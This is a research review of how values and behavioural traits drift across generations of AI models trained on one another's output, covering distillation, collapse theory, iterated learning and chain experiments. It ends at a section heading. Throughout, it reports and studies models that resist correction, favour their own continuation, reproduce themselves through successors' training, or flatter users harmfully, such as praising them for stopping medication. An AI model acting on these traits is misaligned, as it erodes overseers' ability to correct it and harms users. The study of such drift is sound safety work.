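# Detecting Directional Value Drift Across Generations of AI Models

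## What it means for values to drift in a direction

Developers now use existing language models to build new ones. An older model may write some of the text its successor trains on, score the successor's practice answers, or write code that runs the training. A habit of the older model, such as agreeing too readily with users or resisting correction, can therefore pass into the newer model and then into the next. Value drift across generations is the change in such habits along a succession of models. The drift may be directional, meaning that the same procedure shifts model after model the same way, or it may be only an accumulation of random changes. Telling the two apart takes repeated experiments, because a single succession of models can show a smooth trend by chance.

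Quintin Pope described this worry in a 2023 research agenda, written with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, on AIs that improve AIs. Suppose a model has a slight bias against some demographic group, and its developers use it to clean a dataset by deleting whatever it judges factually implausible. It deletes a few too many favourable passages about the group and keeps a few too many hostile ones. The next model trains on what remains, becomes somewhat more biased, and cleans the text more harshly. The example is hypothetical, and real training loops need not behave this way, but it shows how a bias too small to notice in one model could matter after several generations.

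### How a model shapes its successor

The most direct way for one model to shape another's values is to write its training data. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), usually to make a cheaper model or pass on skills, but this can also pass on traits they didn't intend. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same starting model, on the filtered numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, while numbers from a teacher without the instruction produced no such shift. When the teacher was a model that misbehaved broadly after training on insecure code, about 10% of the student's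 answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model (the model from which fine-tuning starts) or closely matched ones. Switching to a new base model would therefore probably block this hidden channel, but a student with any base model could still learn a trait that the text openly expresses.

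A model can also grade or select what its successor learns from. In its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic said that Claude writes conversations and responses in line with the document and ranks possible responses, and that all of this can be used to train future versions of Claude. Ranking alone may be enough to transmit a preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write lists of invented syllables or numbers, eight attempts at a time, while a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored each attempt. The student never saw any text from the judge. Its preference still moved toward the judge's animal in 17 of the 48 combinations of student, judge and material, compared with a twin run whose judge preferred a different animal. The shifts were small. A shift of the size the paper uses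 as an illustration changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animals that students actually named hardly changed.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines reward models, which many developers use to score outputs in reinforcement learning, and traces some of their value biases to the base models they are built on. An older model can therefore influence a newer one through a reward model that nobody intended to have values of its own.

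The remaining route is AI research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, though people still set the priorities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Some of this work acts directly on models' dispositions. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described how AI agents carried out training meant to reduce deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) in other models.

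In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system creating a better one, which creates a better one still. He says a partly automated form, with people still doing some of the steps, seems to exist already. Pope and his co-workers considered the data routes more urgent than improvements to algorithms, partly because a new architecture or optimiser seldom favours one set of values over another, and partly because the models of 2023 were far from doing AI research. The second reason is now much weaker. The data routes are still easier to study, since an experimenter can copy a dataset and swap a judge but cannot as easily isolate the effect of thousands of engineering decisions.

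### Distillation, repeated

The idea of distilling models over and over has its origin in a proposal for making AI safer. Paul Christiano wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed to build the training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. The scheme is known as iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification. Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), wrote the loop down compactly. A human H works with many copies of a simple agent A[0], and the team as a whole can do more than H alone. Distillation then produces a single, faster agent that does what the team did, and copies of this agent assist the human in the next round:

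A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Every round contains a human, who could in principle notice a fault before the next copy inherits it. Most experiments on drift leave the human out and study the bare loop:

M[t+1] = Train(B, data from M[t])

Here B is the base model and M[t] is the model at step t, which writes or selects the data. Without H, the loop's only information about what people want comes from B and the experimenters' prompts.

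Each model M[t] is a *generation*, and the sequence that descends from one starting model is a *chain*. The formula describes a *restarted chain*, in which every generation starts from B and only data passes from one generation to the next. In a *continued chain*, each generation starts from its predecessor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so changes in the weights also accumulate. A *disposition* is a tendency to act or answer in a certain way across many prompts, such as taking risks or resisting correction.

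*Directional drift* is change in a disposition that does not average to zero over repeated chains. *Random drift* is change that accumulates from chance in sampling and training, with no preferred direction. Both occur. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight open models for five generations on a shared pool of one another's text, and all eight moved together toward a style with fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a contrasting case, in which copies of one model were trained on the same reasoning task with different random seeds, and their language diverged until they were less able to follow one another's writing. Both studies concern style and language, and a disposition such as resisting correction might behave differently.

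These tests measure what models do, not whether they have values in some deeper sense. Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to what a model has retained. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked a preference for owls through three chains of ten generations. The share of answers that expressed the preference fell by 34 percentage points from the first generation to the tenth. The trait as measured by a probe, which reads it from activity inside the network, fell by only 11 to 18 points on the same scale, depending on the layer. A behavioural test of the last generation would therefore have underestimated how much of the trait remained.

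### One rise, four explanations

Suppose a research team measures resistance to correction as the percentage of test prompts on which a model argues with, ignores or works around an instruction to change its behaviour. The starting model scores 20%, and the model five generations later scores 26%. The team has run only one chain of models, but the test has so many prompts that sampling error in a single score hardly matters. At least four explanations could account for the increase.

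Values may drift in a direction because something pushes them the same way in every generation. For example, a judge that slightly prefers answers in which the model keeps its position when challenged could add about 1.2 points per generation, or about 6 points over five generations.

The score may instead have followed a random walk. If chance moves it up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points per generation, the total change after five generations has a standard deviation of 3 × √5, or about 6.7 points. About 19 chains in 100 would then rise by 6 points or more, and the same number would fall by at least that much.

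The starting model may also have been atypical. Suppose the base model scores 28, and the fine-tuning that produced the starting model happened to make it unusually docile. If each generation closes a quarter of the remaining gap, the original 8-point gap shrinks to 1.9 points after five generations, and the score rises to about 26. The owl preference in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* fell rather than rose, but it also moved toward the base model, which showed the preference in none of 300 answers.

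Finally, apparent drift may come from a change in the measuring instrument rather than in the models. Teams often use a commercial model as the grader, and its provider may update it during an experiment. The new version might classify a response as resistance when the old one would have classified it as a polite question. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for systems that revise their own evaluation criteria, where a higher score may reflect a change in what the test measures. Even a grader that nobody updates is noisy. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built chains around seven traits and counted a trait as amplified only if its score rose at least 15 points out of 100 above the first trained model, in the fourth cycle or later. They chose that threshold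 to avoid mistaking scoring noise for amplification.

The team can tell all four explanations apart with three more observations. First, it can rescore the starting model's saved answers with the newest grader, which distinguishes a changed instrument from the other three explanations. Second, it can repeat the chain twenty times from the same starting model, with fresh random seeds and one fixed grader, which distinguishes a random walk from a push and from a return to base. Third, it can distinguish a push from a return to base by running chains that start well above the base model's level, for instance at 36.

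| Explanation | Starting model's old answers, scored again | Average end of twenty repeats from 20 | Average end of chains started at 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic push | 20 | 26 | 42 |
| Random walk | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| Return to base | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| Changed grader | 26 | 20 | 36 |

The averages of twenty chains have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 20 from 26. Real cases will be messier because the explanations can be true at the same time. For example, a chain might drift back toward its base while a judge pushes it and somebody updates the grader.

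A return to base is also a slightly awkward fit for the definition of directional drift. All the chains from the docile start tend to rise, so their average change is not zero and the drift from that start is directional. But the rise stops at 28, whereas a constant push continues until it meets the end of the scale or an opposing force. A small rise is worth investigating because it might continue in this way.

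### Why the direction matters, and which way it might go

Chance errors partly cancel across independent chains. If sixteen developers each ran the chain from the example, a random walk would leave some with more resistant models and others with less resistant ones, and the standard deviation of the average would drop from 6.7 points to 1.7. A shared push of 6 points would stay at 6 however many developers there were. The push also grows faster than the random part, reaching 30 points after 25 generations, against a standard deviation of 15. The cancelling does little to help anyone who relies on one particular model, since that model may have drifted far by chance.

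It also depends on the errors being independent. In *Break Step* (2026), reusing one random seed across generations caused a fast change in phrasing, on top of the slow drift that also occurred with independent seeds. Developers whose models train on the same pool of text, as Liu and Han's eight models did, may share errors in a similar way.

Safety researchers worry most about drift toward AI power. The hypothesis is that models come to resist correction a little more, or to favour their own continuation, and pass this tendency on to their successors. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports some early evidence that a model with a say in its successor's training may use it to reproduce itself, and Anthropic has warned that the rare misalignment of present models could compound as they build their successors. But this is one hypothesis among several, and the field is young.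 *Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that little empirical work follows values through training across different settings and seeds.

Drift toward flattery is a serious alternative hypothesis. Roe and colleagues point out that users may systematically favour sycophantic or emotionally warm answers, and developers often train on what users prefer. The two hypotheses predict different results on the invented test. A model that flatters its users will probably give way when they correct it, so its resistance score should fall.

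Drift toward incoherence is harder to distinguish from drift toward power. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes how models that learn from model output lose rare words and phrases first, and three of the eight models in *Break Step* lost coherence within three generations. A model that can no longer follow instructions also fails to follow corrections, so its resistance score could rise without a change in its values. A study that measures resistance therefore also has to measure coherence.

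Finally, values may not drift much at all. In the supervised fine-tuning experiments of Roe and colleagues, where each generation imitated its predecessor's answers, most traits stayed level or faded. When the training data were free-standing documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. But traits could grow reliably from cycle to cycle when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers over those of the original model. This growth mostly vanished when they restarted each generation from the original model.

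## What a chain of models does by chance, and where the learner's own bias takes it

Before running any chains, a research team can predict how the chains should behave if nobody selects the data or intends a change. Chance alone makes chains wander, by an amount that depends on how much independent data passes from one generation to the next. Training also has biases, which can move many chains in the same direction. The theory for both effects comes from genetics and from research on how languages evolve, and it is specific enough to give numerical predictions.

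### When a student copies its data exactly

Suppose a model writes N training examples, and each one shows a certain trait with probability p. Its successor copies the data exactly, so if 31% of the examples happen to show the trait, the successor shows it 31% of the time. The successor's share then has mean p and variance

p(1 − p)/N

Repeating this step gives the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model in genetics of how a gene variant's frequency changes in a finite population when the variant neither helps nor harms. After t generations the variance across chains is

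p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^t]

Suppose a trait starts in 30% of examples. With N = 1,000, its frequency after ten generations has a standard deviation across chains of about 5 percentage points, so about seven in ten chains end between 25% and 35%. With N = 30, the standard deviation is about 25 points, and a chain can easily end with the trait almost gone or in most of its answers. In both cases, the average over many chains stays at 30%.

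A single chain can still look directional, because each generation starts from the share its predecessor happened to reach. If one generation reaches 33% by chance, nothing pulls the next back toward 30%. With N = 1,000, a chain that is above its starting share in generation five has about a 75% chance of being above it in generation ten. If every generation were a fresh draw around 30%, the chance would be about 50%.

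Biologists call this process genetic drift, an awkward name here because the process has no direction. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) remarks that "genetic diffusion" would be more accurate.

Counting how many chains rise and how many fall can also mislead. According to *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, a trait that occupies k of M places in the text eventually takes over completely with probability k/M and disappears with probability 1 − k/M. If 9 of 30 examples show the trait, about 70 chains in 100 will lose it and 30 will end up showing it every time, after about 37 generations on average. The mean is still 30%, but more than twice as many chains have fallen as have risen. A team that only counted rises and falls would report a downward drift that doesn't exist. Starting the trait at 50% removes this asymmetry.

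The same paper covers pipelines that replace only part of the text in each generation. The fraction replaced affects the speed of the process but not the probability of each outcome. Replacing a quarter of the text cuts the variance added per generation to about 44% of what full replacement would add, but the probability of eventual loss is still 1 − k/M. The text that stays is a random sample of the current mixture, so keeping it favours neither outcome. In the paper's example, a simple word-prediction model fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, full replacement had eliminated 53% of the distinct words after twelve generations, and replacing a quarter at a time had eliminated 14%.

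How much chance drift matters for a language model depends on N, the number of independent examples passed between generations. Experiments often pass tens of thousands of examples. If 50,000 are passed and all are independent, the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.006 after ten generations for a trait that starts at 30%, which most tests could not detect. If a model gives nearly the same answer to every rewording of a question, however, a thousand answers to thirty questions may behave more like N = 30. Training also adds randomness, for instance through the order of the student's data. The formula therefore gives a lower limit on chance drift, and measuring the actual amount requires control chains.

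### Why the tails disappear

Some traits, such as how warm a reply is, vary by degree, and a normal distribution is a convenient model for them. In a simulation, the first generation is 100 values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each later generation is 100 new values drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are estimated from the previous generation's values.

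The mean moves randomly, much as the share did. In each generation it shifts up or down by about a tenth of the current standard deviation, and after ten generations the means of different chains have a standard deviation of about 0.3.

The variance behaves differently because its errors multiply. An estimate that is 10% too low followed by one that is 10% too high leaves 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original variance. So even if the estimates are right on average, the variance shrinks in a typical chain. After 100 generations the median chain has about 36% of its original variance, while a few chains with unusually large variances keep the average across chains at its original level. If the mean has not moved, the share of values more than two of the original standard deviations above it falls from 2.3% to about 0.05%, so later generations have almost no examples from which to rebuild the tails.

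This is the simplest case of model collapse, the loss of rare content and then of quality in models trained repeatedly on model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which reported the same loss of tails in language models, image-generating networks and mixtures of bell curves. Xie and Hu (2026) review later research in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. They report that in a loop with no real data, all the probability eventually ends up on a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency, as in the Wright–Fisher model. They also list two sources of error besides finite samples: models that cannot represent the data fully and training that does not find the best fit.

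In a study of dispositions, the main risk from collapse is that rare behaviour disappears. If a model does something alarming in one answer out of 10,000, its successor's training data may contain no example of it, and the successor may never do it. A fall in the rate of alarming behaviour would then be weak evidence that training had made the models safer, since harmless rare behaviour would be disappearing too.

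Later work suggests that collapse is much easier to avoid. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of using the data when fitting bell curves, estimating more flexible distributions and fine-tuning language models. Models collapsed in all three settings when each generation's output replaced all earlier data, but developers can contain the problem by adding new output to the old data instead.

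The Wright–Fisher calculation shows why accumulation reduces random drift so much. Suppose the pool starts with 30 human examples and every generation adds 30 more, copied from the current pool. The second batch is half of the pool, the third is a third of it, and so on, so chance variation in each new batch shifts the pool less. For a trait that starts at 30%, the standard deviation of the pool's share after ten generations is about 0.06, compared with 0.25 under full replacement, and it never exceeds 0.07 however long the chain runs. Accumulation dilutes a directional push in the same way. A chain with full replacement is therefore a sensitive test for drift, but it probably exaggerates the speed of drift in a pipeline that keeps its old data.

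Exchange between chains may also help. *Data Pollination* (2026) reports that, in experiments with 320 language models, populations that shared synthetic data avoided some of the collapse seen in isolated chains.

### Human data as immigration

Many developers add fresh human text in every generation. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats this text as immigration into a population that would otherwise lose its variety. He measures diversity as the probability that two items drawn at random from a model's output are different. If m verified human samples join n copied ones in each generation, and m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at a fraction of the source's diversity:

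2m/(2m + 1)

One human sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%, regardless of the size of the copied dataset.

The rule describes only overall diversity, and preserving a particular rare item takes far more human samples. An item that appears once in 10,000 human samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000, so protecting it takes about that many human samples in every generation. The rule also describes only where a chain settles in the long run. With ten human samples and 100,000 copied ones, settling would take on the order of 5,000 generations, so a ten-generation experiment would show almost none of the change.

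Human text also affects the average, which matters more for a study of directional drift. If human text makes up 10% of the data, each generation closes 10% of the gap between the trait's share in the chain and its share in the human text, so about 35% of the gap is left after ten generations. This shift is directional even though nothing in the models causes it. A team that adds human text to keep its chains from degrading should account for the shift in its predictions, or run some chains without the text.

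Gilestro also tested how closely real networks follow the Wright–Fisher process. Networks that generate sequences collapsed more slowly than the theory predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster. When it was trained only on its predecessors' drawings of handwritten digits, its output fell from thirty kinds of digit to one over fifteen generations. All thirty kinds survived when 10% of the training data was real. He concludes that a real learner behaves like the Wright–Fisher process plus a measurable bias.

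An ordinary sampling setting can create such a bias. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes a model favour its most likely words more strongly. Suppose a trait depends on a single choice between two words, and at a temperature of 1 the model picks the word that expresses the trait 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.8, it picks that word 26% of the time. If every successor reproduces the word frequencies in its training data exactly and samples at 0.8, the share falls below 0.1% after ten generations. A share that starts at 70% rises above 99.9%. Most dispositions depend on many words, so the effect on them will be less tidy, but it could easily be mistaken for a change in values, so control chains need the same temperature as the chains under test.

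### Learners that share a bias

A learner's bias can shape a chain in a subtler way, which researchers first studied in human language. In what they call iterated learning, each person learns a language from the utterances of someone who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied such chains when every learner reasons by Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before hearing any data. It updates these using its predecessor's utterances to get a posterior, then picks a language at random according to the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding a given language in the chain converges to that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain began with.

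The proof works for dispositions as well as languages, and a small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a model can have one of two dispositions. A deferring model accepts a correction 80% of the time and a resisting model accepts it 20% of the time. Every learner gives deferring a prior probability of 0.7 and sees just one example of its predecessor's behaviour. If the predecessor accepted the correction, the posterior probability of deferring is

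(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90

A learner becomes deferring with probability 0.90 if its predecessor deferred and 0.37 if its predecessor refused. A resisting model defers 20% of the time, so its successor becomes deferring with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.48. A deferring model's successor becomes resisting with probability 0.20. These two flows balance when 70% of chains are deferring, which equals the prior. The effect of the starting disposition fades after the first few learners, while the prior affects every generation.

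Passing on more examples does not change the destination, but it can slow the journey enormously.

| Examples passed per generation | Deferring after ten generations, if all chains start out resisting | Deferring after ten generations, if all chains start out deferring | Deferring in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 63% | 73% | 70% |
| 20 | 3% | 99% | 70% |

With twenty examples, a learner can nearly always tell which disposition its predecessor had, so it copies that disposition faithfully. The chain then takes about 150 generations to move half of the remaining distance to the prior. A short experiment with plenty of data could easily miss a bias that would eventually determine the outcome.

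The result also depends on how learners choose. Griffiths and Kalish showed that if learners pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling from the posterior, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of information passed on. In the example, where learners have a 70% bias towards deferring, those who pick the most probable hypothesis after seeing one instance of behaviour always copy it, and in the long run 50% of chains defer. If they see two instances, the prior breaks every tie in favour of deferring, and the figure is 90%.

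The convergence proof assumes that all learners share one prior and one way of learning, that they know how their predecessors produce data, and that every disposition remains reachable from every other. Restarted chains come closest to meeting these conditions. In a continued chain, the prior shifts with the weights, so the chain has no fixed prior to converge to. Lowering the sampling temperature breaks another condition, because the data no longer reflect the predecessor's probabilities.

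Neural networks can amplify a slight bias too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks passed on the meanings of words like "some" and "every", which indicate how many things a statement covers. Individual networks learned monotone meanings slightly more easily. These are meanings, such as "at least three", that stay true when more things are added. The chains started from random meanings and ended up producing monotone ones.

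### From Bayesian learners to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They argued that a model learning from examples in its prompt in effect selects the most probable hypothesis, so repetition should amplify whatever the prior favours until one hypothesis dominates. Their proof presents this as guaranteed after enough generations. The claim is safer as a description of a tendency, because the learners in the example above also choose the most probable hypothesis, yet they keep switching forever.

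Their experiments show this tendency. In one, a language model repeatedly wrote acronyms after seeing those from the previous round. Common words made up between 10% and 50% of the starting acronyms, depending on the condition. By the end, they made up more than 92% in four of the five conditions and 44% in the fifth, which had started at 10%. In another experiment, a puzzle about which objects switch on a light, the researchers hinted at one answer in the prompt. The hinted answer took over faster when the hint was stronger, and more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence against it. However, these models learned only from prompts, and their weights never changed. The paper's one experiment with changing weights used a second model to rank the responses, which adds selection by a judge.

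*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested the theory by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, in restarted chains of ten generations, with five random seeds per condition. Each generation passed up to 50,000 passages to the next. One condition used all the passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger model rated best on tests of whether the text conveyed its content.

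Guo and colleagues mainly measured compositional structure, which is how closely similarity in sentence form tracks similarity in meaning. In the unfiltered LLaMA-2 chains it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a study that stopped after three generations would have reported a rise instead of a fall. Random filtering ended at nearly the same place, 0.33, while quality filtering kept the score at 0.48. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to learning pressure without any need to communicate. In their account, repeated learning first makes language more systematic and then strips out too much of it.

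Guo and colleagues' data on word forms show a steadier trend and complicate the idea that chains return to the base model's behaviour. The share of regular verb forms in English, such as "wringed" for "wrung", rose in every measured generation, from 0.62 in the original text to 0.87 in the tenth generation. The passages the base model wrote for the first generation scored only 0.64, so the chains moved well away from its behaviour. Where a chain settles depends on the whole procedure, including how easily the model learns each pattern and how the experimenters sample its text, so measuring the base model is not enough to find that point. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which may account for part of the trend.

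They also acknowledge that nobody has established when fine-tuning approximates Bayesian learning. Verb forms are also very different from resistance to correction. The evidence that learners' biases steer chains of language models is fairly good for features of language but much weaker for anything resembling a value.

### Starting chains from opposite sides

If the learner's bias drives a chain, where the chain starts should eventually stop affecting where it ends. Guo and colleagues tested this by starting some chains from artificially regular text. Compositional structure fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in these chains and from 0.41 to 0.31 in the others. They take the similar endings as consistent with convergence to a shared prior. But both groups started above their final values, so general deterioration toward a common floor would produce the same pattern.

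A stronger design starts some chains below the suspected resting point and others above it, as in the earlier example of resistance to correction, where chains began at 20 and 36. If the learner's bias is causing the drift, the two groups should converge. The table gives the predicted averages over many chains after ten generations, for a trait that starts at 0.30 in some chains and 0.70 in others.

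| What acts on the chains | Average from 0.30 | Average from 0.70 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A learner's bias that closes a fifth of the distance to 0.50 in each generation | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Exact copying plus 10% human text, half of which shows the trait | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| A constant push of 0.02 per generation | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Exact copying of a two-word choice at a temperature of 0.8 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

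The second start separates a learner's bias from a constant push, as it did in that example, but not from the pull of human text, which also brings the groups together. At least some of the chains should therefore run on model output alone. A gap that stays open is also weaker evidence than one that closes, because faithful copying can keep two groups apart for a hundred generations even when they share a prior, as in the case with twenty examples per generation. Passing on less data would speed up the convergence. Guo and colleagues saw something like this with a tenth of the passages, when compositional structure peaked after one or two generations instead of three.

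Finally, the two groups may come to match overall while individual chains still differ. In the deferring and resisting example, 30% of chains are resisting at any given time in the long run, so a team should compare the full distribution of outcomes as well as the averages. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran 100 chains in which GPT-4 saw ten coin flips, estimated the coin's chance of heads, and then saw ten new flips generated from its estimate. The chains began at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and after twelve rounds most estimates were close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this U-shaped distribution as GPT-4's prior, and it resembles the results of similar experiments with people. But most chains would also move toward 0 or 1 within twelve rounds if each estimate exactly copied the share of heads in the ten flips.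 Comparing chains with different starting points can distinguish the two explanations. Under exact copying, about 30% of the chains that began at 0.3 would end up near 1, compared with 70% of those that began at 0.7, while a shared prior would eventually give both groups the same percentage.

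## Running chains in which each model learns from its predecessor's output

To test such predictions, a research team has to build chains of models. The team has a first model, with or without an installed trait, write data. It then filters the data, trains the next model on what remains, measures that model, and repeats the process. Every step involves a choice that can create false signs of drift or hide real drift.

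### Preparing the first model and its data

The direct way to test whether a disposition drifts on its own is to start the chain with an unmodified model. The drift may then be too small to detect, so most teams give the first model a trait and track it across generations. They can fine-tune the model on examples of the trait, train it on documents that mention the trait, or describe the trait in a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). A system prompt is the quickest method, but the next model doesn't receive it and has to carry the trait in its weights. The first step therefore differs from all later ones because it moves the trait from a prompt into weights, and teams should report it separately.

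The strength of the installed trait also matters, because a score near either end of the scale has little room to move further toward that end. For each model and trait, Roe and colleagues searched for the smallest number of training examples that brought the first model's score past each of five levels (5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 points out of 100), then started chains at each level.

The prompts determine which traits can appear in the data. Roe and colleagues asked for advice about work, health and everyday decisions, and they think these open-ended prompts made growth more likely because they let many traits appear. If the prompts instead ask for the continuation of a list of numbers, the data can carry only hidden signals. A team can also study hidden signals alone by deleting every answer that mentions the trait, but this changes how many examples the next model gets.

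### Restarted and continued chains

The team must also choose the weights from which each generation starts. A model in a restarted chain begins at the base, without the trait, and has to learn it again from the data. Suppose d[t] is the gap between generation t's score and the base model's score, ρ is the share of that gap that training reproduces, and s is a constant push per generation. Then

d[t+1] = ρ × d[t] + s

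If the base model scores 20 and the first model scores 60, the gap is 40 points. When training reproduces 80% of the gap in each generation and nothing else acts on the chain, incomplete copying reduces the gap to 13 points after five generations. In a continued chain, each model has its predecessor's trait before training begins, so ρ is close to 1. The table gives the predicted scores after five generations.

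| Type of chain | From 60, no push | From 60, push of 2 | From 20, no push | From 20, push of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted, ρ = 0.8 | 33 | 40 | 20 | 27 |
| Continued, ρ = 1 | 60 | 70 | 20 | 30 |

The restarted chain that begins at 60 falls by 20 points, to 40, despite a steady upward push. The team can detect the push only by comparing that chain with one that has no push, which ends at 33. Restarting also limits how far a push can raise the score. In a restarted chain, the score settles at s/(1 − ρ) points above the base (10 points here), while in a continued chain it keeps rising. A team that finds no growth in restarted chains therefore can't conclude that continued chains are safe from the same push.

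The formula is a simplification, because real chains do not always settle at the base model's behaviour. In Guo and colleagues' restarted chains, for example, the regular verb forms moved well away from it.

A continued chain does not strengthen its traits automatically. When a model trains on its own output, its probabilities already fit that output as well as any probabilities could. The expected gradient, which is the average direction in which training adjusts the weights, is therefore zero at the start:

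E[∇ log p(x)] = 0, if x is drawn from p

Individual samples still move the weights, so the chain drifts in no consistent direction. With a sampling temperature below 1 or a filter, these movements no longer average out to zero, which can push the chain in a particular direction.

Developers train new base models partly on text from older models, which resembles restarting a chain, except that the base also changes. They also update deployed models repeatedly, which resembles continuing a chain.

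### Seven installed traits

Roe and colleagues followed seven traits: mystical bliss, hopelessness, superstitious faith in luck, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and a form of misalignment that they installed with risky financial advice. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, scored answers to twelve prompts per trait for both the trait and coherence. It graded more than 1,000 models across all the experiments.

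In the supervised experiments, which mostly used restarted chains, small datasets gave erratic results. When the first model had learned faith in luck from 24 examples and each generation passed on 30 or 40 answers, the trait grew. With 26 examples instead of 24, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Larger datasets gave steadier chains, which fits the theory of chance drift. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some chains it lasted at least 20 generations.

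In the document experiments, each model received a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and continued it freely. Roe and colleagues tested three traits in four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Amplification appeared in 12 of 270 trials, of which five involved bliss, five pessimism about Nvidia and two misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models, bliss and misalignment grew in some chains that passed on 30 documents per generation, but stayed level or faded in chains that passed on 50.

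Roe and colleagues then repeated several of the supervised cases that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. When they reused the first model, amplification recurred in none of ten repeats for one luck setting and in five of ten for one sycophancy setting. When they also retrained the first model, it recurred in no repeats of either setting. The table gives the number of repeats that showed amplification across all the settings they tried.

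| Trait | First model reused | First model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Faith in luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted chains | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued chains | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All repeats | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 repeats in which a trait grew from a reused first model. The other traits grew in only 7 of 110 repeats, so the overall rate of 25% is too low for hopelessness and too high for the rest. At least for hopelessness, something about the particular first models made growth likely, so luck in later generations was not the only cause.

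The figures for retrained first models are weaker evidence that amplification is fragile than they seem, because much of the difference comes from failures to install the trait. For hopelessness, 14 training examples brought the first model past 5 points, 16 brought it past 40, and 18 brought it past 80. Because the threshold is so sharp, retraining with a new random seed often left the first model without the trait, so the chain had nothing to amplify. A fairer test would compare the original only with retrained models that start with about the same score.

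Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew stronger. The luckiest model in the supervised experiments answered mostly in repeated emojis, and a hopeless version of Llama kept repeating its apologies. Roe and colleagues think this loss of coherence naturally limits amplification. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because the amplified models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or running up credit-card debt.

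An earlier experiment had suggested that amplification might be common. As Roe and colleagues recount, Wang, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that political bias grew when they repeatedly trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on political documents it had written. That experiment covered only one kind of bias in one small model. Roe and colleagues didn't test political bias, so their results don't contradict this finding, but they make it less plausible that amplification is a general rule.

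### Why preference training made traits grow

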